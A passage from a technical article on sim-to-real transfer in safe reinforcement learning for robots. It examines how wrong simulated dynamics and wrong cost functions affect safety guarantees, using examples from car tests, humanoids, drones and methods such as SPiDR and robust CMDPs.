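| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 m, 8.01 m, 14.38 m, 8.05 m, 8.48 m |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 m, 6.36 m, 5.73 m |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 m, 8.50 m, 7.85 m |
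| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 m, 9.00 m |

Eight track runs used tests that were unsafe in simulation, and five of them were unsafe in reality. Another 15 runs used tests that were safe in simulation, and 14 of them were safe in reality. In the remaining run, which was unsafe, the vehicle came within 1.94 m of the dummy, while the simulator had predicted 5.85 m. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the share of unsafe runs is about 24% to 91% for tests that were unsafe in simulation and nearly zero to 32% for tests that were safe in simulation (calculated from the counts). Neither rate applies to driving in general, because the team chose several tests close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

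Fremont and colleagues list four possible sources of the gap. GPS error may have made the car start in a slightly different place. The simulator's physics were incomplete, and a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Simulated lidar and camera data differed from real data. The driving software ran on different hardware, which changed its timing.

To reduce the effect of the test set-up, the researchers simulated each track run five times using its actual timings. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst point. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the real road sloped slightly uphill. Even repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4 on the same measure.

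The researchers also looked for the cause of each unsafe run. In the collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the 1.94 m near miss and three other runs, it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In the remaining run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

None of these explanations involves the safety measure, which was defined as the same distance in simulation and on the track. But that measure rated the collision, at 2.06 m, as safer than the runs at 1.94 m and 1.58 m, which ended without one. The car extends 2.1 m forward from its centre but only 0.95 m sideways, so the same distance can mean a collision in front of the car and a gap of a metre beside it. A threshold of 2 m would have classed the collision as safe. Comparing simulation with reality can't reveal an error like this if both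 use the same faulty measure.

A more recent study found that simulation missed a larger share of real failures. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested perturbations that might make a navigating robot leave its permitted area. Simulation caught about 67% of the perturbations that made the physical robot fail and missed the other 28. The paper's possible explanations include sensor noise, friction, lighting and camera behaviour. It concludes that a perturbation isn't proven safe just because it causes no failure in simulation.

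### Robots trained under constraints

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies to keep a cost under a limit, which the studies above didn't do. They transferred the policies zero-shot to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. While walking, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 67 cm high, limit its tilt and keep its centre of pressure between its feet. Other policies had height limits for squatting and crawling. The drone had to stay at least 10 cm away from obstacles and from the edge of its arena.

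The reported violation rates all come from simulation. For the hardware, the paper provides pictures, videos and statements, for example that the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena. That is evidence against collisions, but a drone can pass 5 cm from an obstacle, which breaks its limit, and still look safe on video. The humanoid's limits are even harder to check by eye. Training aimed to keep violations to at most one run in ten, and in the squatting task a single 20-millisecond step with the base 1 cm too low could count as a violation.

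The paper's theory doesn't settle the matter either. It bounds the chance of a violation in a run, but with the humanoid's discount factor of 0.99 and 500 steps per run, that bound is almost 300% (calculated from the paper's formula). The training randomised friction, disturbances, errors in joint readings and other factors, but left the cost function fixed.

Work on legged robots has a similar gap. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking controllers for several robots under constraints and tested them in the real world. Their main result is that the controllers performed well after the researchers tuned a single reward coefficient, which gives little evidence of how often the real robots broke their constraints. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the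 share of time a legged robot with an arm violated each constraint, at most 0.08% for the softer ones, but these measurements come from 4,096 simulated environments.

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Unitree H1 humanoid with a method that may end a training run early when the policy breaks a constraint. The policy broke constraints 3.14 times per second in simulation and 10.04 times per second on the real robot, where most violations were of torque limits.

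They then added a filter that adjusts the policy's commands at every step to respect limits on joint position, speed and torque. This reduced the violations to zero in simulation and 0.80 per second on the robot. The researchers attribute the remaining violations to a dynamics error, in which the filter estimates forces wrongly or too late, for instance when a foot hits the ground. The count also relies on the robot's own data, so errors in recorded speeds or torques could account for some of the difference.

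### How researchers measure agreement

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) brings together the measures in current use. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The study tested five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 runs across three simulators and 1,115 on a real arm.

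It reports the Pearson correlation, which is high when real scores rise in proportion to simulated ones, and the Spearman correlation, which looks only at whether the policies come in the same order. A third measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), gives more weight to costly mistakes. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$ and there are $N$ policies,

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulation puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}].$$

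Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 70% and 30%. A simulator that swaps the first two has an MMRV of 0.07, and one that reverses the whole order has an MMRV of 0.47.

| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies on a little simulator data | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

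The study also checks whether the same changes hurt a policy's performance in simulation and in reality. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance the most, and changes in lighting and image quality hurt it the least. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena changes in layout hurt performance the most. Each real success rate is based on about 45 runs per policy and type of change, so its standard error can be over 7 percentage points, and some of the ranking errors may be due to chance.

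All of these measures use success rates. If they were applied to costs, a dangerously inaccurate simulator could get a perfect score. Suppose three policies have simulated costs of 8, 16 and 24 and real costs of 32, 64 and 96. Both correlations are 1 and the MMRV is 0, but with a cost limit of 25, all three policies are safe in simulation and unsafe in reality. More useful measures for a cost limit would be the average difference between real and simulated cost, and the share of policies that meet the limit in simulation but exceed it in reality.

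### Agreement on success without agreement on cost

*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that simulation and reality can disagree about what is unsafe. Its household tasks have safety rules separate from the goal, such as not spilling, tipping or colliding with things. The paper reports 12 matched comparisons, each with 30 runs in simulation and 30 on a real Franka arm. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations.

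With 12 comparisons, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. A violation rate of 20% measured over 30 runs has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so if the true rates differed by only a few points, noise could have hidden a real agreement. Still, the high correlation for success is not evidence that simulated violation rates were right. The correlation for runs that were both successful and safe was 0.88, but this partly reflects the correlation for success, since a run must succeed to be counted.

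One reason for the difference is that a run counts as safe if the robot does nothing. In simulation, policies without task-specific training appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but they broke a rule in 30% to 54% of the runs in which they touched a relevant object. Fine-tuning raised the share of runs in which one policy touched an object from 41% to 84%, and its violation rate in those runs fell from 54% to 21%. Its violation rate over all runs fell only from about 22% to 18% (calculated from these figures). So if a real robot reaches the objects less often than the simulated one, its overall violation rate can be lower even if it is no safer when it does reach them.

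Success and safety can also depend on different sensors. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a mobile robot's success rate fell from 77.1% in simulation to 61.1% over 18 real episodes, mainly because its position tracking drifted. The robot had no collisions in those episodes because a separate safety shield used lidar and didn't need its position. With the shield off, the success rate was still 61.1%, but the robot collided in 27.8% of episodes.

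Even the simulator's collision count can be much less accurate for one policy than for another. *VLPSA* (2026) checked the collisions recorded by the physics engine MuJoCo against the detailed shapes of the objects. The shapes overlapped in 89% of recorded collisions for an ordinary VLA policy, but in only 41% for the same kind of policy with a filter that steers it away from obstacles. Using the raw records would therefore have made the filter look less than half as effective as it was. MuJoCo also sometimes recorded no contact when an obstacle had moved, but these cases made up fewer than one in ten of the collisions the researchers counted.

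### Which mismatch did these tests measure?

The *VLPSA* check isolates errors in the cost function because it counts collisions in two ways for the same motion. But both calculations run inside a simulator, and even the detailed shapes may differ from real objects.

The tests on real machines mostly measured dynamics and observation mismatch. In the Habitat study, success doesn't depend on route length, so the rise in its correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 must come from more realistic motion. The correlation for SPL may also have improved because the simulator stopped mismeasuring slides, but switching off sliding changed both the motion and the measurement. The car tests used the same distance measure throughout. In *MANIGUARD*, either kind of mismatch could explain the disagreement over violations. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) notes more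 generally that different simulator errors can produce the same overall score.

### An experiment that would separate them

To measure cost mismatch, an engineer can score the same real run twice, once with the simulator's cost function and once with an accurate reference measurement. The gap between real and simulated cost then splits as follows:

$$C(\pi; p_{\text{real}}, c_{\text{true}}) - C(\pi; p_{\text{sim}}, c_{\text{sim}}) = \underbrace{C(\pi; p_{\text{real}}, c_{\text{true}}) - C(\pi; p_{\text{real}}, c_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{cost mismatch}} + \underbrace{C(\pi; p_{\text{real}}, c_{\text{sim}}) - C(\pi; p_{\text{sim}}, c_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{dynamics mismatch}}$$

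This split is a derivation, like the one in the first section, but it uses the cost error on real runs instead of simulated ones, because a reference sensor can only measure what really happens. The two splits can give different sizes for each part if the robot visits different states in reality than in simulation.

Suppose the hospital robot has a keep-out zone taped on the floor. Each step inside the zone has a cost of 1, and the limit is 25 per run. Ceiling cameras track the robot, and someone measures where the tape is. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

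| Run | How the cost is computed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulator's map | 20 |
| Real | Simulator's map, positions from the cameras | 22 |
| Real | Surveyed tape, positions from the cameras | 45 |
| Real | Robot's own log | 30 |

Differences in motion add only 2 to the cost, while the wrong map adds 23, so a better model of the wheels would hardly help. The 2 also includes the effect of observation errors on the robot's actions, which an engineer could separate out by repeating the runs with the policy receiving its position from the cameras. The robot's log omits a third of the true cost, so an engineer without the cameras would underestimate the problem.

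The cost part is easier to measure precisely than the dynamics part, because both scores come from the same run and much of the variation between runs cancels. If the cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20, 30 real runs leave a standard error of 3.7 on the dynamics part, even with unlimited simulation. That is too large to distinguish an effect of 2 from zero.

Two additions would make the result more convincing. First, the engineer could move the tape by a known 10 cm in half of the runs. The robot can't detect the tape, so its motion should stay the same, and the measured cost mismatch should change by the amount calculated from the tracked positions. Second, the engineer should test both the final policy and an earlier one, because training tends to steer a policy towards states where the simulated cost is too low.

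*Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already carried out part of this procedure, corresponding to the first two rows of the table. It logged joint angles, speeds and commanded torques from 30 reaches by a real G1, then calculated energy use with the same power model it had applied to simulated reaches. Without a separate power meter, the comparison can't reveal an error in the power model.

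Costs based on contact force need a different procedure. To score a real run with the simulator's cost function, the engineer would have to place the simulated robot in each recorded position and read off the force. With a contact stiffness of 90,000 N/m, a one-millimetre error in the recorded position changes that force by 90 N. The paired force test from the previous section avoids this problem, as long as the simulated and real robots hit the object at the same speed.

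## Do methods built for wrong dynamics also protect against wrong costs?

An engineer who can't find every error in a simulator can still train a policy that stays safe across a range of possible errors. Most methods of this kind allow for errors in the simulated dynamics but treat the cost function as correct.

### Keeping the limit in every model of a set

A robust CMDP replaces the single transition rule with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of rules and enforces the limit for all of them:

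$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi; p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{U}} C(\pi; p, c) \le d.$$

This is stricter than domain randomisation, which only limits the average cost over simulators.

The guarantee is simple. If the real transition rule is in $\mathcal{U}$, the real robot keeps the limit, as long as $c$ is the right cost. The formula takes a maximum over $p$ and none over $c$. If the policy trains on $c_{\text{sim}}$, all that follows about the true cost is

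$$C(\pi; p_{\text{real}}, c_{\text{true}}) \le d + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\bar\rho_{\text{real}}^{\pi}}\big[c_{\text{true}}(s,a) - c_{\text{sim}}(s,a)\big],$$

where the average runs over the states and actions the policy visits in reality. (This is a derivation, not a published result.) A hospital robot could train on waxed floors, worn wheels and heavy loads, and the ten-centimetre strip missing from its keep-out map would still be free of charge in every one of those models.

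Robust CMDPs entered deep reinforcement learning around 2020, with work by Russel and colleagues and by Mankowitz and colleagues. According to As and colleagues, several lines of work followed in 2024. Queeney and Benosman's RAMU used risk measures to make learned values more cautious, Sun and colleagues extended an established constrained algorithm to uncertain models, and Bossens trained an adversary to choose bad dynamics. Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds safe policies, as did Kitamura and colleagues for theirs. This is hard partly because the worst model for reward may not be the worst for cost.

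These methods often require engineers to rebuild their training pipeline, which is one reason domain randomisation remained more popular. SPiDR (As et al., 2025) keeps domain randomisation and changes only the cost.

### SPiDR's bound on the real cost

SPiDR starts from a bound on how much worse a policy can do in reality than in the randomised simulators. The bound uses the Wasserstein distance $D_W$ between simulated and real motion, which is the smallest average shift that would turn the distribution of simulated next states into the real one. If a simulated robot always stops at 1.00 m and the real one always stops at 1.03 m, the distance is 0.03 m.

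Let $L$ be the most that the long-run cost can change per unit of distance between two states, and let $\bar\rho_\xi^{\pi}$ be the share of discounted time that the policy spends at each state and action in simulator $\xi$. Then

$$C(\pi; p_{\text{real}}, c) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, C(\pi; p_\xi, c) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\bar\rho_\xi^{\pi}}\big[D_W(p_\xi, p_{\text{real}})(s,a)\big].$$

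Ordinary domain randomisation keeps the first term on the right under the limit. The second term, like cumulative cost, is a sum over states and actions, so an engineer can add it to the cost function as a penalty at each step. For the penalty, As and colleagues use the largest distance of any simulator, and they prove that a policy that meets the limit with this penalty included also meets it in reality.

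The assumption that $L$ is finite is shaky for yes-or-no costs, because such a cost jumps at its threshold and makes the long-run cost jump there too. (This objection is also a derivation.) The bound is better treated as a reason to use the penalty than as a guarantee for a particular robot.

### From the bound to an algorithm

Nobody can compute the penalty without real data, because both $L$ and the distance to reality are unknown. SPiDR replaces it with a measure of disagreement between simulators. From the same state and action, $n$ randomised simulators each predict a next state $s_i$, and

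$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j}, \dots, s_{n,j}),$$

where $j$ runs over the components of the state, such as positions and speeds. The cost that training uses is $\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$. (Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight and not the Lagrange multiplier of the first section.)

For example, four simulators with different floor friction might predict that a robot will be at 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16 m after one step. The variance is 0.0005, so with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ it adds 0.5 to the step's cost, half the cost of a collision.

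The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of simulators with random parameters, and for each of them a further group of $n$ simulators.
2. Let the policy act in each simulator of the batch. At every step, pass the same state and action to its group and compute $v$.
3. Store the step with the cost $c + \lambda v$ in place of $c$.
4. Train the policy on the stored steps with any ordinary CMDP algorithm.

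This adds little computing time. In three simulated tasks, groups of eight were enough to stay within the limit, and groups of up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

In a simulated task where a cart must swing up and balance a pole, the disagreement grew with the force of the action and was highest near the upright position, where a tiny error decides which way the pole falls. SPiDR therefore steers a policy away from motion that is hard to predict. An error in the shape of an object in the scene affects $v$ only if it changes the motion.

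As and colleagues also prove that the disagreement bounds the distance to reality, up to a remainder. Part of the remainder shrinks as $n$ grows, but another part depends on how far reality lies from the randomised simulators as a whole, and adding simulators doesn't reduce it. The proof also requires the simulators' predictions to have some minimum spread, because zero variance would underestimate any mismatch.

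### The race car and the Go1

The researchers tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Training took place entirely in simulation.

The car had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. Each step within a set radius of an obstacle added a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash was penalized more than a gentle touch. Each step outside the arena added a cost of 1. A motion-capture system measured the car's position and orientation, and a filter estimated its speed from them.

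The Go1 had to follow commands to walk forwards, sideways or in a circle. Its legs can hit each other when its joints bend too far, so the cost was 1 on any time step when a joint passed 75% of its limit. Each policy ran ten times on the Go1 and five times on the car.

In both tasks, the policy trained with plain domain randomisation stayed within the cost limit in simulation but went far over it on the real machine, while SPiDR's policy stayed within it in both settings. On the car, SPiDR's policy also earned more reward, because the other policy drove too fast and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both policies lost a similar amount of reward in the move to reality. Switching the learning algorithm on the Go1 to PPO, another standard algorithm, gave the same pattern of costs.

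With SPiDR, the Go1 robot also walked through every trial without falling, while with RAMU it followed the commands in only 12% of trials. RAMU trained its policy in a single simulator without randomisation, so this comparison is weak evidence about robust CMDPs in general.

Two easier remedies failed. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of the randomised throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomisation safe. Training to a lower cost limit reduced the real car's cost, but not enough to meet the original limit. When the training limit was set to zero, the solver did not find a policy that met it, and the real car still exceeded the original limit.

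These trials are good evidence about wrong dynamics, but they can't show how SPiDR handles wrong costs, because the researchers reasonably chose costs that were easy to measure. They picked joint angles for the Go1 because its sensors measure them accurately without filtering. On the car, the cost is calculated with a formula from fixed obstacle positions and motion-capture data. The simulated, true and recorded costs were therefore probably close to each other in both tasks.

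### The missing term

As and colleagues define the simulated and real environments with one shared cost function. Without that assumption, their bound becomes

$$C(\pi; p_{\text{real}}, c_{\text{true}}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, C(\pi; p_\xi, c_{\text{sim}}) + \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\bar\rho_\xi^{\pi}}\big[c_{\text{true}} - c_{\text{sim}}\big]}_{\text{missing cost term}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\bar\rho_\xi^{\pi}}\big[D_W(p_\xi, p_{\text{real}})\big],$$

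where $L$ now refers to the true long-run cost. This is a derivation, which adds the cost term of the earlier two-part split to the published bound. SPiDR's penalty covers the last term only. If the simulators miss real cost events in 3% of discounted time and report no false ones, a guarantee of 5 becomes a guarantee of 8.

The penalty can still accidentally cover some cost error if it is larger than needed to cover the dynamics gap. In the six simulated tasks, the penalty always exceeded the measured gap, but only barely for a walking humanoid.

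The disagreement penalty can also help if the simulators disagree most where the cost is wrong. In the earlier delivery robot example, the fast corridor had a simulated cost of 2 and a true cost of 20, while the slow one had a cost of 4 in both. With a limit of 5, the penalty must add more than 3 to the fast route and at most 1 to the slow route. A suitable $\lambda$ therefore exists only if the simulators disagree more than three times as much about motion in the fast corridor as in the slow one. This is plausible because fast driving is harder to predict, but the disagreement depends on the floor and the wheels and is unrelated to why the simulator misses the collisions.

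The way engineers choose $\lambda$ can remove this accidental protection. As and colleagues advise starting with a large value and lowering it on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the robot's log misses the same events as the simulator, the measured cost will be lower than the true cost, and the engineer will lower $\lambda$ too far.

### A guide for the real world

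*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is how to keep a robot safe while it continues to learn after transfer. The method first trains a policy called the guide, which receives costs but no task reward. The guide earns a bonus for moving around, because otherwise it could stay within the cost limit by standing still. In the new environment, a second policy, the student, learns the task. As soon as a cost occurs, the guide takes over for the rest of the run.

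Zubia and colleagues disturb the guide's actions during training to prepare it for unfamiliar dynamics. They compare random noise, an adversary that tries to raise the cost, and a bonus for acting unpredictably. A robot whose actions keep going slightly wrong has to leave room for error, which should also help when its mass or friction changes.

In their theorem, a guide is safe in the new environment if it is safe under every transition rule within some distance of the training rule, and that distance is large enough to cover the new environment's possible dynamics. The theorem includes no measure of the difference between the training cost function and the new environment's cost function. The proof treats them as the same function, although this is not one of the theorem's three numbered assumptions.

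The tests used three simulated navigation tasks and 64 combinations of mass and friction, with both values between 0.5 and 1.5 times those used in training. In the easiest task, which had a cost limit of 5, the guide without action noise had an average cost of 317 across all combinations and 805 in the worst one. A guide with noise averaged 0.1, with a worst case of 3.2. In the hardest task, the same amount of noise raised the worst-case cost from 537 to 859. Zubia and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare noise levels, since they come from a single batch of guides.

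They then trained students in the middle task with a heavy robot on a slippery floor. In the first round of training, a student with a noise-trained guide had almost 100% less excess cost than a student learning alone. However, low-cost guides did not always teach well, and some guides that seemed robust in the first environment did poorly at keeping a student safe.

A wrong recorded cost would disrupt the handover. If the student brushes a door handle and the cost is recorded as 0, the student stays in control. Noise has the opposite effect, because a false alarm hands control to the guide. The force sensor from the earlier wiping example had about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 safe readings, so the guide would take over in most runs and the student would have few chances to finish the task.

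### Staying inside a safe set

A limit on cumulative cost allows some violations. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, instead require a high probability that a robot stays in a safe set throughout a run. Their example is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose tilt affects its position but not the reverse. They train the policy in a simplified model where the drone instantly reaches any tilt the policy commands. On the full system, an ordinary controller moves the drone toward the commanded tilt.

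The cost is 1 on each step outside the safe set. Training keeps the expected number of such steps below $\delta$, so the probability of leaving the set at all is also below $\delta$ in the simplified model. On the full system, the probability of staying inside throughout is at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{L_p}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D).$$

Here $e_0$ is the difference between the requested and actual tilt at the start, $\alpha$ is the share of that error that remains after each step, and $D$ bounds how much the requests change over the run. $\beta$ sets how much error each change causes, and $L_p$ sets how strongly an error in tilt affects the drone's next position and velocity. With the invented values $\delta = 0.05$, $L_p = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $e_0 = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $D = 2$, the guarantee falls from 95% to 87.5%. A controller that corrects errors faster would bring the guarantee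 closer to 95%.

Rabiei and colleagues use the same safe set in both models. If the simulated safe set includes a strip of space that a pillar really occupies, the drone could hit the pillar even if it followed every requested tilt perfectly. The guarantee then drops further, by up to the probability that the drone enters the strip. If a policy flies through the strip in 30% of runs, the guarantee could fall from 87.5% to 57.5%. This extension to differing safe sets is derived from their guarantee.

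Limiting the peak cost of a run, meaning the highest cost at any one step, is another way to rule out single bad moments, and it keeps small errors from adding up. If a graded cost is never off by more than $e$, neither is the peak, whereas the cumulative cost can be off by $100e$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. (This, too, is a derivation.) But a peak limit doesn't help when $e$ is large. In the earlier impact example, the rigid engine reported 100 N where the real force averaged 500 N, and one error of that size is enough to break a peak limit.

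### A policy that works out where it is

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) gives each environment its own transition rule, reward and cost function, so unlike the other three papers, it formally allows for cost mismatch.

The method trains an encoder, a network that condenses a set of recorded steps into a short list of numbers describing the environment. Each step contains a state, an action, the next state, a reward and a cost. The policy receives this description along with the current state, so it can act differently on ice and on dry tarmac. The networks stay fixed after deployment, but the description becomes more accurate as the robot collects steps.

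The description is poor at first, so the policy starts out cautious. Han and Feng bound the excess cost caused by an inaccurate description by a constant times the description's error. The policy's critic predicts a distribution of possible cumulative costs, and a setting $\eta$ between 0 and 1 determines which part of it the robot averages over. At $\eta = 0$ the robot uses the average over all outcomes, and at $\eta = 0.9$ the average over the worst tenth.

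For example, suppose an action has ten equally likely outcomes. Seven have a cost of 0, and the other three have costs of 10, 20 and 50. The average is 8, which meets a limit of 10. At $\eta = 0.5$, only the worst five outcomes count. Their average is 16, which exceeds the limit, so the robot adjusts the action to lower the predicted cost. As more data arrives, $\eta$ falls, and simulations run beforehand determine how quickly it can fall.

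The tests used a navigation task and a driving task. Deployment here meant 64 new simulated environments, not a real machine.

| Method | Navigation: reward | Navigation: cost (limit 10) | Driving: reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| No randomisation | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
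| Training against observation attacks | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |

Only Han and Feng's method had an average cost below the limit in both tasks. SPiDR slightly exceeded the limit in navigation, by less than the reported spread of 1.65. The driving rewards vary too much for a firm ranking, with spreads of 161 for Han and Feng's method and 200 for SPiDR. When the robot began without the cautious setting, its navigation cost started above the limit and fell as the description improved.

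Adversarial training against observation errors, shown in the last row, greatly reduced costs under such errors in the experiments of Liu, Guo and colleagues. In these new environments, however, it went well over both limits, so its protection against one kind of mismatch did not carry over to another.

The encoder could detect a wrong cost function if the training environments had different cost functions. For example, if the radius of a hazard varied between 20 and 40 cm in training, and the robot recorded a cost 35 cm from the centre, the encoder could infer that this hazard was large. The robot would first have to incur the cost and log it correctly.

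The method can't infer a kind of cost that no training environment contains. Han and Feng assume that the real environment falls within the range of the simulated ones, and a door handle missing from every simulator violates that assumption. The cautious setting doesn't help either, because if every simulated outcome of brushing past the door has a cost of 0, the average of the worst tenth is also 0.

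### Can the cost become part of the state?

A defender of these methods has a good reply. The distinction between dynamics and cost is partly a matter of bookkeeping, and an engineer can remove it by adding the cost to the state. Let $y$ be an extra component of the state that stores the cost of the previous step:

$$y_0 = 0, \qquad y_{t+1} = c(s_t, a_t).$$

The new cost function simply reads off $y$, and this is the same in simulation and reality. Whatever was wrong with $c$ is now an error in how the state changes from one step to the next. Each cost arrives one step later, so the discounted sum is $\gamma$ times the old one, and a limit of 5 becomes 4.95 with $\gamma = 0.99$. (The argument and the results below are derivations.)

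Formally, a robust CMDP's guarantee covers the true cost if its uncertainty set contains the real transition rule for the enlarged state, including $y$. SPiDR's first bound also still holds, because the Wasserstein distance now includes the difference between $c_{\text{sim}}$ and $c_{\text{true}}$.

But the algorithm uses disagreement between simulators instead of that distance, so it can't detect a cost error that all the simulators share. Suppose eight simulators have different values for friction and mass but the same flat door. When the robot brushes past, all eight predict $y = 0$, although $y$ should be 1 on the real robot. The variance of this component is therefore zero, and the penalty is unchanged.

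The formal guarantee fails at the same point. To show that disagreement bounds the distance to reality, As and colleagues assume that the real next state is not too improbable under the randomised simulators. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if a real event has zero probability in every simulator. A real cost of 1 where every simulator gives 0 is such an event, so the theorem does not apply. The rewritten problem still assumes that the cost is right, as part of the assumption that the simulators roughly cover reality.

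If some of the simulators do include the handle, the penalty starts to work. Let $q$ be their share. The average simulated cost of brushing past is then $q$, and the variance of $y$ is $q(1-q)$. Together they reach the true cost of 1 if

$$q + \lambda\, q(1-q) \ge 1, \quad \text{which means} \quad \lambda \ge \frac{1}{q}.$$

A weight of 2 is enough if half the simulators include door handles, but if only one in a hundred does, the weight has to be 100. This also multiplies the penalty for every uncertain movement elsewhere, so the robot may become too cautious to be useful. A robust CMDP needs the handle in only one of the models in its set, because it uses the worst case across them, but both methods still require someone to think of including door handles.

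### When randomising contact parameters helps

Contact physics is the most promising case for these methods, because the same parameters affect both motion and cost. In the earlier example of a 1 kg robot hitting a post at 0.5 m/s, three contact stiffnesses gave peak forces from 52 to 785 N. An engineer who randomises stiffness across those three values also randomises the force cost.

How much this helps depends on the method. Suppose the three stiffnesses are equally likely, each run contains one impact, and an impact above 150 N has a cost of 1. At 0.4 m/s the forces are 42, 120 and 629 N, so the average cost is about 0.33. Plain domain randomisation limits only the average cost, so with a limit of 0.4 it accepts this speed, even though the robot would exceed 150 N every time it hit the stiffest post. A policy that had to avoid the cost under all three stiffnesses could hit the post at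 no more than about 0.095 m/s.

SPiDR's standard penalty would largely miss the cost mismatch, because the simulated robots move almost identically despite the different forces, so their next states barely differ. Adding the peak force to the state would expose the difference, but the variance of that force, measured in newtons, is about 68,000 at 0.4 m/s, while the variances of position in metres are far below 1, so no single $\lambda$ suits both. Adding the yes-or-no cost is more practical, since its variance can never exceed 0.25.

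The range also has to include the real contact. In a rigid engine, the engineer can randomise friction and bounciness but not how long an impact lasts. For the same robot and a time step of 5 ms, raising the coefficient of restitution from 0 to 0.5 raises the simulated force from 100 to 150 N. If the real contact lasts 1 ms, the real force is at least 500 N, and no coefficient of restitution brings the simulated force near it. Training in several physics engines at once would vary the forces more, since MuJoCo gave lower peaks than Drake and Bullet for the same cube. But if the engineer loads the same building map into all of them, the keep-out zone will still end in the same place in each.

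## How can a policy be trained against a range of possible costs?

An engineer can also vary the map, the threshold, the force scale and anything else that goes into the cost. The policy then has to stay within the limit under every resulting cost function, while the simulated motion stays the same. In small problems with finitely many states and actions, this is easier than allowing for wrong dynamics.

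### The limit as a weighted sum

A solver for a small problem can choose the occupancy measure directly instead of searching over policies. With $\rho(s,a)$ for the expected discounted number of visits to each pair of state and action, the cost limit becomes

$$\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d.$$

Both this and the reward are linear in $\rho$. The transition rule adds one linear equation per state, setting the visits to that state equal to the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The resulting policy picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$.

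Now let $e(s,a) = c_{\text{true}}(s,a) - c_{\text{sim}}(s,a)$ be the simulator's error, and suppose the engineer knows only that $e$ lies in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{E}$. A policy keeps the true limit for every error in the set if

$$\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c_{\text{sim}}(s,a) + \underbrace{\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, e(s,a)}_{\text{margin}} \le d.$$

The margin is how much the uncertainty lowers the limit for that policy. Wrong transition probabilities are harder to handle because they change the equations that determine $\rho$. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) gives this difficulty as the reason earlier work on CMDPs with uncertain parameters mostly dealt with uncertain costs. Robot learning research emphasizes uncertain transitions instead.

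### A box of errors

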